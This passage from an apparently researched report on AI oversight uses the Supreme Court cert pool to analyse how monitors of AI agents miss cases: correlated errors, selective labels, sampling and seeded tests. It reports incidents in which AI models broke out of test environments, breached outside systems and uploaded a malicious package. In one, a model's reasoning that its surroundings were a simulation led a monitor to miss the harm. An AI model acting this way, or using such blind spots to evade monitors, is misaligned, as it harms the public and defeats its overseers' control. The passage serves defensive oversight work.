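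Newer measurements report the correlation between errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts a group of *n* correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

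For the nine judges, this gives about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91 percent of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On average, the correlation between errors was nearly the same for pairs of advanced models from different companies as for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Advanced models shared few errors with small open-weight models, which anyone can download.

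Running several copies of one model adds the least. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a 2026 study of AI forecasters, found an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model. By the formula above, the study estimates that ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

The table applies these correlations to two monitors that each miss 20 percent of concerning cases.

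| Pair of models | Correlation of errors | Share that both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One advanced and one small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 5% |
| Two of the nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10% |
| Two of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 13% |
| Two copies of one model (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*) | 0.68 | 15% |

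The studies used different tasks, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide. None tested monitors on agents' transcripts, and errors in answering questions include more than missed misbehaviour.

Researchers also dispute what the correlations mean. Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed question sets used by Kim and colleagues, this time accounting for each question's estimated difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases the correlation became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that nearly all the models share makes a question look hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation vanished even though those models probably have much in common. Hossain and colleagues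 instead estimated difficulty from the small models' errors, and the correlation among advanced models hardly changed.

The remedy depends on why both monitors missed a case, although the joint-miss calculation counts it as missed regardless of the reason. If the models share a blind spot, a different kind of model may catch the case. If the case is hard for every model, the developer needs other evidence, such as a complaint from someone the agent harmed.

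### Choosing the second monitor

A developer that uses one model family for every stage gets little protection from adding another monitor from that family. Switching to a competitor's best model may help less than expected, since the most advanced models share many errors. A weaker but less similar model can be the better addition. If the current monitor misses 20 percent of cases, adding a strong monitor that also misses 20 percent, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.56 with the first monitor's, leaves 13 percent that both miss. Adding a weak monitor that misses 40 percent, with a correlation of 0.07, leaves about 9 percent. The weak monitor may raise more false alarms, however, so the developer has to compare false alarms too.

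The simplest test is to run each candidate on the seeded cases that the current monitor missed. If the monitor missed 40 of 200, the strong candidate in this example would catch about 14 of the 40 and the weak one about 21, even though the strong one would catch more of the full 200.

Two monitors can also disagree often without being more useful together than one alone. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that monitors gave very inconsistent results, with GPT-4o-mini the most prone to over-flagging and GPT-5-Nano the most prone to under-flagging. If the monitor that flags fewer cases flags only ones that the other also flags, it catches nothing new.

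A majority vote among many models discards many correct answers. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. An oversight team can make better use of a lone dissenter than a vote can, because a person can read the transcript and check. But if 15 monitors each flagged a different 1 percent of harmless transcripts, people would have to read 15 percent of them, so two or three well-chosen monitors are more practical.

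### Reports from people and from the agent

A second monitor reads the same transcript as the first, so both can miss harm that the transcript doesn't show. People outside the pipeline may have other information. The user who lost spreadsheet rows after running ChatGPT's macro knew about the loss without understanding the code.

The value of user reports depends on which incidents they cover. Suppose there are 100 incidents, of which the monitor misses 20 and users report 10. If users report only blatant incidents that the monitor has already flagged, their reports add nothing. If they report 10 at random, about two will be ones the monitor missed. If the monitor missed all 10, the reports halve the number of incidents that go undetected. A developer should therefore track how many reports reveal incidents the monitor missed, as well as how many arrive.

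Reports also need a route that the monitor doesn't control. If the same model sorts complaints, it may dismiss one for the same reason it passed over the transcript. For reports from staff, the developer could adopt a version of the discuss list, in which a person reads every report once, whatever score the monitor gave the case. A consumer product with millions of users would get too many complaints for people to read them all, but staff could read a random sample from each category.

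**Staff** often know what the agent was supposed to do. An engineer may see at once that nobody asked for logging to stay off, and will report it more readily if the first response is mild. OpenAI also draws on its customers' knowledge. After its monitor stops a conversation, the company advises developers to have the user or operator compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes. This helps identify false alarms and repair damage, but OpenAI gives this advice only after the monitor has noticed something.

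**Outside researchers** may use different methods and have no project to protect. But they can't read a company's internal transcripts unless the company gives them access, whereas interest groups that file briefs at the Court can read the petition.

Outsiders can also rely on the same cues as the screener. SCOTUSblog keeps its own list of promising petitions. Collins explains in *How the justices decide … which cases to decide* that the site first removes petitions from people who have no lawyer or can't pay the filing fee, because the Court rarely hears them. The list therefore does little to help find worthy unpaid petitions that the clerks missed. Outside researchers would have the same problem if they examined only the transcripts a company's monitor flagged.

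**Appeals** are easier to bring against false alarms than against misses. A customer whose agent has stopped knows about it and has a reason to object, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume the conversation. Nobody appeals when a monitor misses sabotage, because nobody knows there was a decision. An appeals process could add to the pressure to flag less. To balance this, when a developer closes a case, it could tell whoever reported the incident and let them ask for a different person to review it.

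**The agent** may know more about its actions than anyone else. A developer could give it a simple way to report a mistake, such as deleting the wrong jobs, directly to a person. This should work best for accidents the agent recognises. An agent that misunderstood its instructions may see nothing to report, and one hiding sabotage has a reason to stay silent. If an agent reported 60 percent of its accidents and none of its sabotage, its frequent reports could make it seem more trustworthy than it was. The developer should treat a report as evidence, but give little weight to the absence of one.

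### Harms with nobody to complain

Every petition at the Court comes from the losing party, but many AI incidents have nobody in that position.

| Harm | Who bears it | Who could raise the case |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a user's files | The user, who will probably notice | The user |
| A chatbot flatters a user into a bad decision | The user, who may be pleased | Someone who reads a sample of satisfied users' conversations |
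| A chatbot improves a scam message | A victim who never sees the conversation | Fraud investigators, if they can trace the message |
| An agent weakens a safety test | People who later use the product | The team that relies on the test |
| An agent secretly copies a model's weights | The company, and perhaps the public | Security staff who monitor file access |

For some of these harms, a developer can appoint a person or a separate model as an advocate to look for cases on behalf of people who can't complain. One advocate might represent future users and search unflagged transcripts for changes to safety tests. Another might represent people who receive messages that the model helped write.

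Each advocate could send the review queue up to two cases a week that the monitor could not block. The limit would keep advocates from overwhelming the reviewers. Advocates would still have only the available records. If an agent copies a file on a system that keeps no logs, an advocate who reads transcripts may find no sign of it, so the developer has to improve the logging first.

Even where people can complain, the number who do is a poor measure of harm. The Dallas Express reports that Supreme Court filings have fallen by about 56 percent since the 2006 Term, with the steepest decline among people who can't afford the usual costs. These people may have fewer grievances, find it harder to file, or see less point in trying. If complaints about an AI agent fall by half, the developer should check whether reporting has become harder before concluding that the agent has improved.

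## Judging how much the screener decides

Like a falling number of complaints, a high rate of agreement between a screener and the people it serves can mislead. If the Supreme Court grants 1 percent of petitions, a clerk who recommends denying every one will agree with the Court 99 percent of the time without reading any of them. In *Secret Agents*, a lecture on clerks' work, Stras (2014) calculated that the average pool clerk covered 222 petitions a year and that the Court granted about 0.8 percent of petitions. At those rates, the Court would disagree fewer than two times a year with a clerk who always recommended denial.

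The same arithmetic can make a useless AI monitor look better than a useful one. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, 10 of them concerning, a monitor that never flags anything classifies 99.9 percent of the transcripts correctly. The monitor that catches 8 of the 10 and raises 100 false alarms is right on 99.0 percent.

Agreement is therefore a poor measure of influence, which is how often the screener's advice changes a decision. Influence also isn't the same as harm, since a clerk who notices that the Court has no power to hear a case may change a justice's vote for the better.

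### Two studies that seem to conflict

For a 2007 essay, Stras used Justice Blackmun's papers to study about 20,000 pool memos from the 1984, 1985, 1991 and 1992 Terms. Blake and colleagues cite the essay's finding that clerks and justices agreed on more than 98 percent of petitions. The next table combines figures from ABA Journal and its later article, *Cert Pool Clerks Getting Stingier While Docket Shrinks, Study Says*. The last row is a rough calculation that counts each opinion as one grant.

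| | 1984 and 1985 Terms | 1991 and 1992 Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Justices in the pool | 6 | 8 |
| Recommendations to grant | 218 | 169 |
| As a share of petitions | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Opinions the Court issued | 310 | 230 |
| Disagreement between pool and Court | 1.46% | 0.86% |
| Disagreement if clerks had always recommended denial | about 3.6% | about 1.9% |

Clerks disagreed with the Court much less than they would have by always recommending denial. Their disagreement was about 41 percent of what that rule would have produced in the earlier terms and 45 percent in the later ones, so by this standard agreement did not improve. Raw disagreement fell mainly because the Court was taking fewer cases from a larger number of petitions.

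The pool also recommended fewer grants than the Court made. In the SCOTUSblog interview *"Ask the Author" with David Stras*, Stras put the ratio of recommended grants to actual grants at about 70 percent every year. In *The Supreme Court's Gatekeepers*, a short summary of the essay on SCOTUSblog, Stras claimed only that the recommendations correlated with the Court's decisions.

Palmer reached a seemingly opposite result by studying only cases that the Court had agreed to hear. The memos came from the papers of Justice Powell, who had destroyed his records on petitions that the Court denied.

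| What the memo recommended | 1972–74 Terms (310 cases) | 1984–85 Terms (296 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | 24% | 51% |
| Grant, by implication | 9% | 0% |
| Deny | 5% | 24% |
| Deny, by implication | 3% | 0% |
| Another step, such as calling for a response | 13% | 25% |
| No recommendation | 47% | Under 1% |

Clerks began recommending a specific action consistently in the 1981 Term, which is why the last row falls so sharply. Even in the later period, they recommended granting only about half of the cases the Court took and advised against granting nearly a quarter.

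Palmer also used votes recorded in Justice Brennan's papers to test whether shared memos had turned the pool's members into a voting bloc. The 1971–72 figures show how the five original members voted before the pool existed.

| Share of granted cases | 1971–72 | 1972–74 | 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pool members voted the same way | 32% | 41% | 15% |
| At least four pool members did | 74% | 71% | 64% |
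| All justices outside the pool did | 48% | 40% | 48% |

The drop from 71 to 64 percent is stronger evidence against a bloc than it looks, because Justice O'Connor had joined the pool by then, and adding a sixth member cannot break up a group of four that already agrees. The evidence from the pool's first years is less clear. Pool members voted unanimously more often than before, while the justices outside the pool did so less often, as one might expect if shared memos had some effect.

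Palmer then checked whether pool members voted together as the clerk had recommended. In cases with a clear recommendation, at least four did so 58 percent of the time in the early period and 55 percent in the later one. In 10 percent of the later cases, every pool member rejected the recommendation. In 29 of the later cases, at least four pool members followed a recommendation to grant while every justice outside the pool voted to deny. That had happened only once in the early period, but the 29 cases were only a tenth of those granted. Palmer concluded that the memos served mainly as summaries and not as a screen.

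### How both sets of figures can be true

Suppose the Court receives 10,000 petitions and grants 100, and the clerks' recommendations in those 100 cases divide as Palmer found for 1984–85.

| Clerk's recommendation | Court grants | Court denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 51 | 20 | 71 |
| Another step | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Deny | 24 | 9,805 | 9,829 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Clerks made a clear recommendation to grant or deny in 9,900 cases, and the Court agreed in 9,856 of them, or 99.6 percent, the kind of figure Stras reported. Yet clerks recommended granting only 51 of the 100 cases that the Court took, as in Palmer's study. The rates differ because the first includes the 9,805 petitions that clerks and justices both rejected, which Stras counted but Palmer could not.

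The real figures for 1984–85 fit together in the same way. Stras counted 218 recommendations to grant, and Palmer found 151 of these among the cases the Court took, which suggests the Court turned down about 67. Palmer also found 71 cases that the Court took despite a recommendation to deny. That makes 138 disagreements in roughly 8,700 petitions, or 1.6 percent. Stras reported 1.46 percent, an unsurprising difference because the two studies counted cases differently.

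### Petitions that nobody rescued

In the invented example, the justices granted 24 petitions that clerks had recommended denying. This is good evidence that justices sometimes overrule clerks, but it doesn't show how many worthy petitions were among the 9,805 that both rejected. A study of granted cases would produce the same figures whether there were 10 or 300.

The rescues show that the clerks' recall was at most 76 percent, because clerks recommended granting, or at least looking further into, 76 of the 100 cases that the justices took. If the justices would have wanted another 100 of the 9,805 petitions, recall was only 38 percent.

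Palmer acknowledged that the missing records made the evidence incomplete, but argued that most denied petitions are frivolous, so agreement about them doesn't show influence. That is probably true of most of them. But if even 1 percent of the 9,805 denied petitions deserved review, the Court would have missed 98 cases, almost as many as it granted.

The bloc test, which looks for deference to clerks, has a similar gap. It leaves out every case in which the whole pool followed a clerk's advice to deny. Six justices belonged to the pool in 1984–85, so if all six voted to deny, only three remained, one short of the four votes needed to grant review. The Court therefore had to deny those petitions, and none could appear in Palmer's sample.

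Some rescues may also have begun with justices who did not use the pool. Three justices were outside it in 1984–85, and one of them, Justice Brennan, evaluated petitions without help even from his own clerks, according to Blake and colleagues. Rescues that started with Brennan would be evidence that independent readers are valuable, but little evidence of whether pool members questioned the memos. Such rescues may be rarer today, with only two chambers outside the pool.

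Palmer's evidence therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that justices often used their own judgement on the cases they examined. The memos could still have kept them from examining other cases.

In the SCOTUSblog interview, Stras identified 35 cases from the 1984 and 1985 Terms that the Court took even though the clerk had recommended denial and there was no circuit split. Many were criminal or employment cases, and many depended on their particular facts. A better-known one, *Goldman v. Weinberger*, concerned an Air Force rule that prevented servicemen from wearing a yarmulke.

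These 35 cases are about half of the 71 that Palmer counted. In these cases, the clerks may have applied their usual criteria correctly while the justices wanted the case for some other reason. More careful clerks would not have solved this problem. A developer can sort its own rescues the same way, separating cases where the monitor misapplied a criterion from cases that no criterion covered.

### Why a screener and a decision-maker agree

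High agreement can arise because most cases are easy, because both sides apply the same criteria, or because the decision-maker defers to the screener.

Easy cases account for much of the agreement between justices and clerks at the Court. The appellate lawyer Howard Bashman looked informally at the memos and concluded that the vast majority of petitions fall far short of the criteria for review, according to ABA Journal. If easy cases explain the agreement, it should drop once they are set aside, and it does. Black and colleagues found that only about 75 percent of votes followed the clerk's recommendation on petitions that reached the discuss list.

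Easy cases can also hide large changes in how people handle hard ones. Suppose 9,600 of 10,000 petitions are easy and everyone agrees on them. If justices agree with clerks on 75 percent of the other 400, overall agreement is 99 percent. If the justices stopped using their own judgement on those 400 and always followed the clerks, overall agreement would rise by only one percentage point, to 100 percent.

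Palmer favors shared criteria as the explanation for the agreement. Clerks learn what the justices want to hear, and Stras suggested that clerks can infer from the shrinking docket alone that they shouldn't recommend too many grants. In that case the justices influence the clerks, and agreement rises without anyone deferring to a memo. If shared criteria explain all of the agreement, a justice who never saw the recommendation should agree with it as often as one who did.

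But if justices defer, changing the recommendation should change some votes. Wallander's comparison with Justice Stevens, who did not use the memos, suggests that the recommendations did change votes.

When Wallander excluded memos written by a justice's own clerks, the remaining recommendations no longer had a statistically significant effect on the votes of any of the four pool justices he studied. Some of the apparent deference to the pool may therefore have been justices' trust in their own clerks. The effects were small to begin with, so the reduced sample may also have been too small to detect them.

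### Whether the pool shrank the docket

Even if clerks did change many votes, we would need to know what the Court lost before calling that harmful. Stras thought the pool might have contributed to the fall in the number of cases the Court heard, but later examined a rival explanation. *The Supreme Court's Declining Plenary Docket* (Stras, 2010) compared how often individual justices voted for review in the 1986 to 1993 Terms, when the Court's annual output fell from 152 opinions to 87. The data covered 2,528 cases in which at least one justice had voted for review or offered to provide the fourth vote.

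| Departing justice | Votes for review per term | Successor | Votes for review per term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan | 129 | Souter | 83 |
| Marshall | 125 | Thomas | 72 |
| White | 216 | Ginsburg | 63 |

These three changes reduced the number of votes for review by about 252 per term, slightly more than two average justices cast in total. Much of the decline may therefore reflect which cases the new justices wanted to hear.

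The two explanations overlap, though, because Brennan and Marshall had been outside the pool and their successors joined it. But White and Ginsburg were both in the pool, and the change from White to Ginsburg accounts for about 60 percent of the lost votes. That is good evidence that the change in justices mattered apart from any effect of the pool.

Every justice except Stevens, by then the only one outside the pool, voted for review less often in the 1992 and 1993 Terms than in 1991, which fits the theory that clerks were responsible. But clerks recommended 83 grants in the 1992 Term, compared with 86 the year before, so a change in their recommendations can hardly explain the first year of the decline.

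Even if the pool did shrink the docket, this did harm only if the missing cases were worth the justices' time. The equivalent question is easier for an AI developer to answer, because people can investigate whether a discarded transcript contained a real problem.

### Reassuring figures about AI monitors

A developer might report that its reviewers uphold most of the monitor's flags, but a screener can achieve a high uphold rate while missing most of the real problems. In the earlier threshold example, a screener that escalated only near-certain cases sent people 20 transcripts, 14 of them real problems. Reviewers who judged them correctly would uphold 70 percent, even though the screener missed 26 of the 40 real problems. At the overseer's much lower threshold, people received 500 transcripts, including 38 of the 40 real problems, and correct reviewers would uphold fewer than 8 percent.

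A high uphold rate could also mean that reviewers defer. Someone who confirms every flag without opening the transcript upholds 100 percent of them.

Another reassuring report is that the monitor caught every incident staff had noticed. Like Palmer's sample, this starts with cases that somebody found. If staff noticed 20 typical incidents, a monitor with a recall of only 86 percent would still catch all of them about one time in twenty. The incidents staff notice are probably not typical, because people tend to notice blatant ones. GovAI raised this objection when OpenAI offered evidence of this kind. The comparison is also circular if staff learned of some incidents from the monitor's alerts.

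### Figures that would reveal influence and harm

The overturn rate among escalated cases is more useful if the developer reports it separately for each recommendation. Suppose a monitor recommends investigating 60 cases and closing 140, and reviewers reject its advice in 15 of the 60 and none of the 140. The overall overturn rate of 7.5 percent suggests that the reviewers are exercising some judgement, but they accepted every recommendation to close. Either the monitor was right about all 140 or the reviewers were not checking them. The developer can test which by seeding cases with wrong recommendations to close and counting how many of those recommendations the reviewers reject.

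When people rescue something the monitor discarded, they reveal a miss that overturn rates can't show. The developer should publish the number of rescues and how people found them. If staff examine 100 discards at random and find 3 real problems, a pile of 10,000 probably contains hundreds. But 3 rescues prompted by employees' complaints show only that the monitor missed at least 3.

A developer can measure a recommendation's influence directly by withholding it from its own reviewers at random, which researchers cannot do with the justices. Suppose the monitor recommends closing 400 cases, and the developer hides that recommendation in a random half of them. Reviewers close 190 of the 200 cases where they see the recommendation and 170 of the 200 where they don't. Seeing it therefore raises the closure rate by 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points.

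Whether this influence is harmful depends on how many of the 20 additional cases that reviewers closed were real problems, which the influence measure doesn't capture. If thorough investigation suggests that all 20 were harmless, the recommendation saved work without causing losses. But suppose 5 were real problems, and investigating a real problem prevents an average loss of $5,000. Investigating all 20 would have prevented $25,000 of losses, so the recommendation did more harm than good unless an investigation costs more than $1,250.

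This experiment measures only the effect of the recommendation. Reviewers in both groups still read the monitor's summary, which may lead them to close a case before they reach any recommendation. To measure the summary's effect too, the developer would have to give a third randomly chosen group only the transcript.

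## Checking what was not escalated

Randomly withholding a recommendation shows the recommendation's effect only on cases that reached a reviewer. Nobody has examined the cases that were not escalated, so there is no record of which ones contained a real problem.

### Answers that exist only for the chosen cases

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because the right answer, or label, is known only for the cases someone chose to examine. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it in 2017 using bail decisions, an example that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through. Court records show whether a defendant released before trial came back for it, but nobody can know whether a defendant kept in jail would have done so. A program that predicts who will fail to appear can therefore learn only from the people judges released.

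Medicine has a version of this problem called verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It occurs when a patient's test result affects whether doctors order the definitive test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a quick test is positive for 80 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. If doctors give the definitive test only to the 170 patients who tested positive, they find only the 80 cases the quick test caught, so its recall appears to be 100 percent when it is actually 80 percent.

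Checking a few of the other patients helps only if the doctors also account for the fraction they checked. Say they give the definitive test to a random tenth of the 830 who tested negative, and find 2 cases among those 83. If they simply add those 2 to the 80 cases the quick test caught, it seems to have caught 80 of 82, or 98 percent. But because they checked only a tenth of the patients, the 2 cases represent an estimated 20, and the corrected recall is 80 of 100, or 80 percent.

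The correction works because the doctors chose the 83 at random. In practice, they would probably choose patients who looked ill, and multiplying by ten would then exaggerate the number of missed cases. Adjusting for the symptoms in the patients' files may not be enough, because a doctor may have reacted to something that nobody wrote down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this situation with judges who know more than the recorded data show, and derives only a range of possible answers. To get a single figure, it has to assume that the recorded data account for the choice and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

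An AI developer has an advantage here because it can choose at random which discarded items people read, giving each one a known chance of review.

### Justice Powell's files

Justice Powell destroyed his records on denied petitions, leaving the Court's best-known gap of this kind in his papers. Palmer therefore could not count how often the Court turned down a case a clerk had recommended hearing, or how often it followed a clerk's advice to deny.

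Stras later used Justice Blackmun's papers to count both. But even with a complete set of memos and votes, a reader can't tell how many denials were mistakes. A frivolous petition and one with a circuit split that the clerk overlooked both appear as a recommendation to deny followed by a denial.

To find splits (disagreements among lower courts) that the clerks missed, a researcher would have to go back to the petitions. The researcher could draw 300 denied petitions at random and ask experienced lawyers to look for splits without seeing the clerks' memos. The lawyers could agree on many of the splits the clerks had missed, even if they never agreed on which petitions deserved the justices' time.

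A developer that deletes unflagged transcripts after 90 days would create the same gap Powell did. Anthropic discovered its January break-in only in August, so such a policy would have destroyed the evidence months earlier. But keeping everything is expensive, and transcripts can contain private data. A compromise is to keep a random sample of unflagged transcripts for longer, along with every transcript where an agent had access to sensitive systems.

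### How retraining preserves a blind spot

A filter can learn mistakes from tired reviewers, as described earlier, but its blind spots can persist even if every reviewer is right.

Suppose a monitor raises 200 flags a month, 100 about disabled logging and 100 about unusual network requests, and 10 of each are real problems. The filter sends reviewers all the logging flags, but it sends a network flag only if the request went to an address on a list of known threats. Ten network flags meet that condition, and 4 of them are real problems. Reviewers judge all 110 cases correctly, and the developer retrains the filter on their verdicts.

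The new training data contain no network request to an unlisted address. If the developer tries to get more data by labeling the discards as harmless, the filter also trains on 6 real problems with the wrong label. Either way, a test on the reviewed cases will show that the old filter passed 14 of 14 real problems to reviewers, when it actually passed 14 of 20. After a year, the developer has 168 confirmed examples, none from the blind spot.

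*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. The simplest reason is that these corrections usually give extra weight to under-represented cases, and if reviewers have never seen a request to an unlisted address, the data contain no such case to weight.

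One proposal is to use the consistency of experts to fill in some of the missing labels. If experienced people nearly always make the same decision about a type of case, that decision can serve as the label. This is reasonable when many people reach the same conclusion independently. It would be a poor method for an automated filter, which always discards the same type of case because it applies the same rule each time.

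*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) used a simulation to measure how much predictions suffer when an outcome becomes known only if a person decides to take the case further, as happens with hotlines for reporting child maltreatment. Because the cases were simulated, the researchers could check predictions against the true outcome of every one. Hiding the outcomes of cases that were not taken further made every method worse except a model that simply imitated the human decision, which was on record for every case. That result should not reassure a developer, because a filter that imitates reviewers will also overlook the cases they wrongly pass over.

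Sending a random tenth of the discarded flags to reviewers would break the loop. In the example, that adds 9 cases a month. The chance that they include at least one real problem is 47 percent in the first month and 85 percent within three months. The developer should count each of these cases ten times when retraining the filter.

Another way to check cases that were not escalated is to use several screeners with different standards. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on the observation that a case one decision-maker leaves unexamined might have been examined by another. If cases are assigned at random, researchers can use the differences between decision-makers to learn about the labels missing from unexamined cases.

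Suppose a developer randomly sends 10,000 flags to a strict filter and another 10,000 to a loose one. The strict filter passes 500, of which 200 are real problems, and the loose one passes 2,000, of which 320 are real. Since random assignment makes the two sets similar, the strict filter must have discarded about 120 real problems that the loose one would have passed. It therefore passes at most about 63 percent of real problems. The true figure could be much lower, because this comparison doesn't count problems that both filters discard.

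### Reading a random sample

The most direct check is to read some discards chosen at random. If a share *p* of all discards are real problems, the chance that *n* of them all turn out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a simple approximation, known as the rule of three:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / n

Here the miss rate is the share of discards that are real problems. If a team reads 300 discards and finds no real problems, it can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below about 1 percent. A rate of 1 percent would still mean 100 missed problems in 10,000 discards.

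The next table shows how fast the work grows for a team that reads 50 transcripts a week.

| Discards read, all clean | Highest plausible miss rate | Misses still possible per million discards | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 6 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 14 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 12 years |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 115 years |

When problems are rare, a small sample that contains none provides almost no evidence about recall. In the report's first example, 10 of 10,000 transcripts were concerning and the monitor missed 2. A random sample of 300 discarded transcripts would include neither of those 2 about 94 percent of the time. If the monitor had missed all 10, the sample would still include none of them about 74 percent of the time.

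The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every problem they read. If they recognise only half, finding no problems in 300 readings rules out only miss rates above 2 percent.

A developer could have an AI model read 300,000 discards instead. If the model recognises 80 percent of each kind of problem, the limit rises only from 1 in 100,000 to 1.25 in 100,000. But if it shares a blind spot with the original monitor, it will miss the problems in that blind spot even if it reads every discard. People therefore still need to read a small random sample, mainly to look for common kinds of problem that no model has flagged.

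When a sample does contain problems, the estimate is still rough. If reviewers find three problems in a sample of 300 discards, the sample rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. In 10,000 discards, that means between about 20 and 290 misses. Even 20 may be enough to justify changing the filter.

### Sampling more where the risk is higher

A team can find more misses with the same effort by reading a larger share of the discards that seem risky. It must then correct for this uneven sampling by dividing the number of problems found in each group by the share of that group it read. In this invented example, a team reads 300 of 10,000 discards.

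| Group of discards | Number | Read | Problems found | Estimated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the monitor's threshold | 500 | 200 (40%) | 8 | 20 |
| Lower score, but access to sensitive systems | 1,500 | 60 (4%) | 1 | 25 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 40 (0.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 9 | 45 |

Without the correction, the team would extrapolate from 9 problems in 300 to 300 misses in the whole pile, instead of 45. If 45 is right, a plain random sample of the same size would have found only one or two of them. The team can also study why the monitor missed each of the 9 problems and turn each one into a test case.

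The estimate of 45 is uncertain, though. More than half of it comes from a single problem in the middle group. The team found no problems in the 40 it read from the last group, but by the rule of three, the miss rate there could still be as high as 7.5 percent, or 600 more problems. If the team had read 100 in the near-threshold group and 140 in the last one, it would have found fewer problems but lowered that upper limit to about 170.

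It is better to group transcripts by signs that don't depend on the monitor, such as an agent's permissions or a computing job that ended unexpectedly, than by the monitor's score alone. If the team uses only the score, it will read the fewest transcripts where the monitor was most confident, including any it misclassified with high confidence. Every group should have some chance of selection, because no correction can recover problems from a group that nobody reads.

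### Following seeded cases to a reviewer

Random samples are inefficient for rare problems because most of what reviewers read is harmless. The developer knows in advance that every seeded test case is a problem, so 100 of them can give a usable estimate of recall.

The developer should add the cases to live traffic before they reach the monitor and record what happens to them at each stage. Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 100 seeded cases, the filter passes 60 of those, and reviewers open 48 and recognise 36 as concerning. End-to-end recall for these cases is 36 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 27 to 46 percent.

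Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the seeded cases, so that nobody suspends a real project over an invented incident. The developer should also spread the cases out, because reviewers who normally see one real problem a week would become unusually alert if ten seeded cases arrived in one week.

The main objection is that seeded cases may not resemble real ones. Anthropic had an unusual chance to examine this after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the results of running the company's current monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. In the table, the offline monitor is meant mainly to catch sabotage, and the auto-mode classifier blocks dangerous actions by Anthropic's coding agent.

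| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Actions that the auto-mode classifier would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would probably have missed it; flagged about 1% of actions | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have caught it; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model remarked on the harm | 7% |

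Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor's flag rate rose to about 50 percent.

Three incidents are too few to estimate recall, but the reason for the miss shows a limit of testing on synthetic attacks. An earlier version of the monitor had flagged 91 percent of a set of them. Even a large set would not have exposed this weakness unless it included attacks in which the agent argues that its actions are harmless.

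A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and escalate a case if either run flags it, though this would add false alarms. Always hiding the reasoning would be a poor remedy, because the monitor seems to have needed it to catch the internal research model.

Realistic cases are hard to produce. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in simulation, models did severe harm only in runs where they had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Its tests before release had also never included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, so they gave no warning of the incidents.

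Real incidents are probably the best source of seeded cases. A developer can make many variants of one incident by changing the names, moving the harmful action deeper into the transcript, or deleting the remark that revealed what the agent was doing. These variants will be realistic, but they will resemble problems somebody has already found. The developer also needs random samples, because they can reveal a problem nobody thought to seed.

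### Searching 481 million transcripts

A developer that has kept its old transcripts can search them again whenever it gets a better model or learns of a new kind of problem. An incident at OpenAI prompted the largest published example, Anthropic's 2026 search. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They had also breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic then looked for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests and described three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

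To save time, Anthropic had AI agents do that search of about 141,000 transcripts, and the agents missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The set contained the fourth incident, the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation.

Reading a random sample of the 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed this miss, because the January transcript was not among them. A developer can look for such gaps by comparing its list of transcripts with records that someone else compiled for another purpose, such as bills for computing time. Any test that appears in the bills but not among the transcripts needs an explanation.

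Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. It worked in two stages:

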